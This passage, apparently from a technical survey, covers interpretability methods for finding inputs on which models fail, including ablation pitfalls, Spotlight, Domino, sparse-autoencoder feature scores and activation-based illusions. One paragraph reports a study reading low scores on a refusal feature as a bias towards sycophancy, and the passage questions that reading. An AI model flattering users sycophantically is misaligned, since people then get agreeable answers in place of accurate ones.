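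Removing a neuron may also change how other components behave. Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron becomes active when the right answer's lead is small and adds 1.5. Removing the first neuron then lowers the logit by only 0.5. To detect this, a researcher can remove the first neuron while holding later components at their original activations, so that the logit falls by the full 2.0. Stolfo and colleagues similarly held the final normalization fixed, but to find the route by which a neuron acts.

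The effect measured with everything free to respond predicts what will happen if an engineer deletes the unit, while the effect measured with later components held fixed shows what the unit contributes in the intact model.

### Checking for general damage

Removing a unit may raise the loss on one task because it harms the model generally. If the loss on birthplace questions rises from 2.0 to 2.6, a researcher should also measure the loss on ordinary text. If that rises from 3.0 to 3.6, the unit is no more important for birthplaces than for ordinary text. If it rises only to 3.02, the effect is fairly specific to birthplaces. The comparison tasks should have answers of similar length.

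General damage to a model can also look like an improvement, because any intervention that makes the model less confident lowers the loss on its confident mistakes. For example, halving logits of 4, 2 and 0 lowers the loss on the least likely token from 4.14 to 2.41, even though the model has learned nothing about the right answer. A researcher who looks only at the model's errors might conclude that the removed unit was causing them.

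It helps to compute the ablation effect separately for items that the intact model got right and items that it got wrong:

| What the unit does | Effect of removal on the loss for right answers | Effect of removal on the loss for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Causes errors | little change | falls |
| Makes the model less confident | falls slightly | rises |
| Makes the model more confident | rises | falls |
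| Supports the task in general | rises | rises |

Accuracy provides another check, because removing a unit that causes errors should correct some wrong answers, whereas changing only the model's confidence leaves its top answer the same. An entropy neuron can have a large effect on the loss and almost none on accuracy. Most of the follow-up studies that intervened on H-neurons measured correctness or hallucination rates, so they could have missed changes in confidence.

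A researcher can also remove the effect of confidence from the loss. Temperature scaling does this by dividing all the logits by one constant, chosen to minimize the average loss on separate data. Oikarinen and Weng calibrated their classifier this way before computing losses. Refitting the constant after each ablation would go further. If a unit's effect disappears after this adjustment, the unit was mainly changing the model's confidence. If the loss on wrong answers still falls and the loss on right answers does not rise, the unit is a much better candidate for a cause of error.

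## Using units to describe which inputs fail

A unit that has no effect on the loss can still help an engineer describe the inputs on which the model fails. Anyone can test a description such as "the model fails on negated questions" without access to the model's activations.

### From a unit to a description

In an invented example, a model answers 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and one unit's activation correlates with error. The researcher sorts the questions into bands by activation and reads a random sample from each band:

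| Activation | Questions | Error rate | Typical questions in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8,000 | 20% | All kinds |
| Low | 1,000 | 22% | Questions with "only", "few" or "without" |
| Middle | 800 | 40% | "Which of these countries doesn't have a coast?" |
| High | 200 | 55% | "Which of these is NOT a mammal?" |

"Negated questions" is a better description than "questions with NOT in capitals", the one suggested by the questions with the highest activations, because it covers both the middle band, which contains 320 errors, and the high band, which contains only 110. The samples also need to include questions that the model got right, so that the researcher can tell whether something the failed questions share, such as being long, is just as common among the others.

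The description has to be precise enough that someone can apply it without seeing the activations or the model's answers. The researcher then collects or writes new questions that fit it, and pairs each with a similar question that does not. For example, "Which of these is not a mammal?", with three mammals and a lizard as options, could be paired with "Which of these is a mammal?", with three reptiles and a dog. The two questions have nearly the same topic, length and chance of a correct guess.

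Suppose that in 400 such pairs the model gets both questions wrong in 56, only the negated one wrong in 84, and only the plain one wrong in 28. The error rate is then 35% on the negated questions and 21% on the plain ones, a difference of 14 points with a standard error of 2.6. In the original data, the model was wrong on 43% of the questions in the upper two bands and 20% of the others. Some of that 23-point gap probably came from topic or difficulty, or from luck in picking this unit out of thousands. The 14-point difference between paired questions supports the description regardless of how the researcher arrived at it.

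### Decision trees on image features

Some of the first systematic versions of this procedure dealt with image classifiers. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) described the failures of a standard ResNet-50 using units from the last hidden layer of a second ResNet-50. The second network was trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because units in such networks are easier to visualize.

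For each class of image, one study chose the 20 units whose activations were most informative about whether the classifier was wrong. It then fitted a decision tree, which splits the images according to whether a unit's activation is above or below a threshold. The study judged each group by its error rate and error coverage, the share of all errors in the class that fall in the group.

The classifier was wrong on 30.9% of purses. When one unit was below its threshold, the error rate was 41.8%, and these images accounted for 64% of the errors. It follows that they made up 47% of the purses and that the error rate on the rest was 21.0%. The images that activated the unit most showed buckles, while randomly selected errors from the below-threshold group showed purses without buckles. Among images the classifier labelled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, the error rate was 31.8% when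 a unit that seemed to respond to dog collars was low and, by the same arithmetic, 16.3% otherwise.

Both failing groups consist of images with low activations, so the most activating images show only what the group seems to lack. A "buckle" unit's activation might also be low when the purse is small in the picture or faces away from the camera. Singla and colleagues measured the error rates on the same images they used to fit the trees, which were also the classifier's training images. They chose these images because there are about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set.

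Singla and colleagues mainly tested whether people could understand the units. Paid workers found more than 800 of 1,200 visualized units reasonably easy to describe. In a second study, all 14 machine-learning practitioners could describe at least one of the two groups they saw, and ten could describe both. These results show that the descriptions are readable, but testing whether a missing buckle is associated with errors would take new photographs of otherwise similar purses. The researchers call their analysis correlational and leave tests with altered images to later work.

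### Searching a whole vector space

A group of failing inputs need not correspond to any single unit. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, therefore searched all the coordinates of a network's final hidden layer together for a region with high average loss. Each input gets a weight

k = max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre)², 0)

and the search adjusts the centre and τ to make the weighted average loss as large as possible. With τ at 0.25, an input at the centre has a weight of 1, an input at distance 1 has 0.75, and an input at distance 2 or more has 0. The total weight has to stay above a minimum, which was 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. Without it, the region could shrink to the single worst input.

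For a model that classified product reviews as positive or negative, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. The individual reviews with the highest loss were much less informative because most were mislabelled, for example scathing reviews with four or five stars. For a model that predicted the perceived gender of faces, the regions included profile views, young children and faces in shadow. The results for question answering and chest X-rays were ambiguous.

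D'Eon and colleagues validated the search by comparing it with ordinary clustering. On three of four data sets, the first region the search found had a higher average loss than any cluster. This confirms that the search finds regions with high loss, but not that the descriptions of those regions are right. The researchers mostly named the regions by inspecting the same data they had searched, although existing labels for age and race supported some of the names in the face data. They warn that the method can reveal a systematic error but can't prove that a model has none.

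Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, made validation much more rigorous by building 1,235 test cases in which they knew the failing group. In some cases the group was rare in the training data, and in others many of its labels were wrong. In the rest it lacked a clue that the classifier had learned to rely on. (A real example is a classifier that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, which are a treatment, and so misses patients who don't have one yet.)

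Domino represents each input by a vector from a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same vector space. It groups the inputs using their vectors, true labels and predictions, so each group tends to contain similar inputs with the same kind of mistake. To describe a group, Domino subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class from the group's average vector, then picks the phrase whose vector best matches the result.

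Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted the groups on one part of the data and scored them on another. Domino found the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35 to 41% of the groups, depending on the type of group.

The measure of success is lenient. It is the share of correct inputs among the ten that fit a group best, so the rest of the group could be a mixture. It also counts only the best match among all the groups Domino proposes, and an engineer who didn't know the answer could not tell which group that was.

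On natural images, the classifier's own final-layer activations gave a precision nearly 15 points lower than CLIP vectors did. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading clue, presumably because its activations then contained that clue. A classifier that fails on night photographs because it never learned to distinguish them from other photographs may have no unit that identifies them, in which case a search over its units would miss the failure.

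### Benchmark scores weighted by feature activity

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look for failing groups in language models with sparse-autoencoder features. They studied five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on ten benchmarks that cover facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. For each item, they averaged a feature's activation over the tokens to get s, and took the benchmark's own mark for the model's answer, between 0 and 1, as m. The feature's score on the benchmark is

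score = (sum of m × s) / (sum of s)

If three questions have activations of 2, 1 and 0 and the model gets only the first one wrong, the score is 1/3, although the accuracy is 2/3. For a feature that is simply on or off, the score is the accuracy when active. In general,

score = average m + covariance of m and s / average s

so a feature scores below the model's overall accuracy exactly when its activation correlates with error. The score is an activation-performance correlation on a different scale.

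This score, like accuracy when active, tends to be most extreme and noisiest for rare features. For three of the models, Bohacek and colleagues sensibly limited their examples of the best and worst features to those active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 items.

They then averaged each feature's scores over the benchmarks in which it was active, which confounds the scores with benchmark difficulty. If a model gets 90% right on an easy benchmark and 40% on a hard one, a feature active only on the hard one scores 40% even if it is unrelated to which of those questions the model gets wrong. A feature active on both, and also unrelated to error, scores 65%. Subtracting the model's accuracy on each benchmark before averaging would solve this. Difficulty also varies within a benchmark, and Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may only mean that a feature is active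 on the hardest items.

Each feature's score measures how often Llama 3.1 8B was right on items that activated the feature, whatever those items tested. The features with the best scores had labels related to programming and commitment to helping the user. The features with the worst scores included ones labelled as politely rejecting inappropriate requests, cooking times and palindromes. Bohacek and colleagues interpret the contrast between helping and refusing as a bias towards sycophancy, but a low score for the "politely reject" feature doesn't show that the model is bad at refusing. A language model judged 4.9% to 34.5% of Llama's features to be relevant, depending on the benchmark.

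They mainly checked whether the scores were stable. They repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the items each time, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.014. Because the repetitions share most of their items, the scores vary only about half as much as they would with entirely new items. In another check, removing the 100 items most closely associated with the 100 worst features raised the median score by 1.3%. This was predictable, because the model's failures on such items had made those features rank worst.

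They also scored Llama's answers with features from a different model, Gemma 2 2B. The best and worst features had themes similar to those of Llama's own, though the matches were loose. For example, "Explaining time requirements and duration" in Llama was matched with "Dates and numeric sequences" in Gemma. If another model's features work roughly as well, the features are useful as descriptions of the text but provide little evidence about how Llama arrives at its answers.

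### When the highest activations mislead

A language model labeled the features using examples with high activations. The main objection to such labels is that a readable description of a unit's highest activations may miss most of what the unit does.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows that these descriptions can depend on the data set. One neuron in BERT's final layer seemed to respond to song titles, but of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the ones that activated it most had nothing to do with song titles. According to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons in that study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four data sets. This is partly because each data set contains only a narrow range of possible sentences. The BERT paper recommends testing on several data sets.

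A unit can also respond to different things at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of neurons in ResNet-50 into eight equal bands. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. If a classifier with such a neuron often confused dog breeds, the neuron's activation could correlate with error. An engineer who looked only at the images that activated the neuron most would then conclude that the classifier fails on snow.

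They answer the objection by describing the neuron's whole range of activations and testing the description on new data. Each description is a weighted sum, such as 0.6 × (chance that the image shows a dog) + 0.3 × (chance that it shows snow). A separate model estimates these chances for 10,000 images not used to write the description, and the sum predicts the neuron's activation on each image. For neurons near the output of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for three earlier methods that focus on high activations.

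Even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones and scored the result on a scale where 0 means no better than using the neuron's average activation and 1 means reproducing the original losses. Their descriptions scored 0.07 and the earlier descriptions scored at most 0.02, so most of what these neurons do remains undescribed.

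How well a description predicts a unit's activation matters less for finding failing inputs than for explaining the unit. For example, the description "negated questions" may predict the activation poorly, because the unit also responds to "without", but still pick out questions on which the model does badly. A description can also predict the activation almost perfectly and be useless for finding errors, if the errors come from a small part of the inputs that fit it. A researcher therefore needs to test whether the description predicts error, even if it has already been shown to predict activation.

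### Changing the input instead of the unit

Bohacek and colleagues did this for one low-scoring feature in Qwen3 4B, labelled "Foreign languages, names". They wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly 80% of the time without names and 30% with them.

This is only suggestive evidence of a weakness with foreign names, though they call it direct evidence. The difference between eight right answers and three has a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 by Fisher's exact test, and all 20 runs use the same problem. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of foreign names from that of names in general, since the other version had no names. A stronger test would use many problems, each in three versions: without names, with common English names and with Arabic names.

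The experiment is nevertheless the right kind, because the two prompts differ only in the names. A reliable difference would show that adding the names causes errors, though not whether the feature causes them. An engineer could still act on the result by collecting more training examples with such names or checking the model's answers to such questions more carefully. Data collection was the most popular remedy among the practitioners in Singla and colleagues' study.

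Tjuatja and Neubig likewise present the features in *BehaviorBox* as a source of hypotheses to test. They found that the difference in perplexity between two models did not correlate with the number of features that distinguished them. A large gap in average loss may consist mostly of scattered differences with no common description, so a search for failing groups can leave much of a model's error unexplained.
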